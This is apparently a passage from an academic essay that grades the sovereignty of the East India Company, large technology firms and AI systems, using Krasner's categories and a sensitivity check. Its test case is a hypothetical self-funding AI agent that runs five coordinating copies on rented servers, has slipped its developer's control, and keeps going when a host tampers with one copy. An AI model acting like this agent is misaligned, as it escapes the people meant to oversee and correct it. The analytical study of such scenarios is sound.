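A large technology company's profile falls between those of the Company and its own AI systems. Srivastava and Bullock quote two commentators who consider big technology firms effectively sovereign in the digital realms they have created. Such a firm decides what its platform carries and sets rules that sellers and users follow because they would lose too much by leaving. It can also resist governments. Singh and Reuel mention companies that refuse to comply with censorship laws or requests for data, threaten to relocate, or keep their models' design secret from regulators.

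The firm is a legal person with property and contracts, but it has no territory and no right to raise an army. Amodei thinks AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build the tools of an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. The East India Company's charter made such acts lawful.

Governments delegate some functions to technology firms. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Srivastava and Bullock describe as "co-regulatory", platforms help carry out public rules. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish two ways of understanding sovereignty. If it is an institution, it belongs to states, which exclude companies from it, but if it is a practice, states may need companies to exercise it. On the second view, a platform that removes illegal content takes part in governing, but the authority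 it uses is still largely the state's.

States also have strong ways to take power back. Singh and Reuel list antitrust cases, export controls, compulsory safety evaluations, and limits on a company's access to chips or the electricity grid. A firm that needs a large, constant supply of electricity is easier to stop than an army in Bengal was in 1770. But a state that depends on the firm may hesitate to use these measures. In Singapore, for example, the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024.

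Singh and Reuel's main argument is that states and AI companies often strengthen each other, so a gain for one need not be a loss for the other. The East India Company's conquests enlarged Britain's power as well as its own, and a government that uses a company's surveillance software may gain control over its citizens while the company gains control over the government's data. Because two entities can both move from "no" to "yes" on the same subject, a tester can't infer a loss in one profile from a gain in another.

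They also cite Coroado, who does not expect big technology companies to replace states, because economic power does not necessarily aim at political power and cannot necessarily replace it. The East India Company weakens that argument. Its founders wanted spices, and it became a government partly because ruling Bengal was more profitable than trading there. Parliament, rather than a lack of political ambition, eventually held it back. The argument is stronger for present-day firms, because states have already claimed all the land and keep standing armies on it.

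### Changing the entity and requiring land

A sensitivity check repeats the grading from a different starting choice and shows which entries change. The self-funding agent is a good test case. Suppose it earns its income from translations and runs five copies on rented servers in five countries. The copies share their earnings and their goal. The developer has lost the keys, and if one host tampers with a copy, the other four stop trusting that copy and carry on.

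| Kind | All five copies, functional domain | One copy, functional domain | All five copies, land required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Some. The agent decides what its accounts accept | None. The host controls the copy's connection | None. The agent holds no land |
| Domestic | None | None | None |
| International legal | None | None | None |
| Westphalian | Yes, in fact | None. The host can pause the copy and edit its memory | Yes, in fact |

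Testing the group of copies instead of a single copy changes two entries, even though the technology is the same in the first two columns. The group excludes outside authority because no single host can change what the group does, but each copy is under its own host's control. A critic could therefore test one copy to argue that the agent is harmless, and an enthusiast could test all five to argue that it is sovereign.

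If the test requires territory, only one of the agent's entries changes. The agent no longer counts as controlling flows, because without territory it has no border. Its Westphalian entry stays the same, because Krasner's definition concerns who takes part in an entity's decisions, and an entity can make decisions without holding territory. Someone applying the test more strictly could reply that only territorial states can have Westphalian sovereignty, in which case that entry would change too.

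The land requirement would barely change the East India Company's results, because it ruled Bengal, but the technology company's control of its platform would no longer count. The agent's results for domestic and international legal sovereignty are "none" in every version of the test, so a tester can report those two with some confidence, but its positive results all depend on which version is used.
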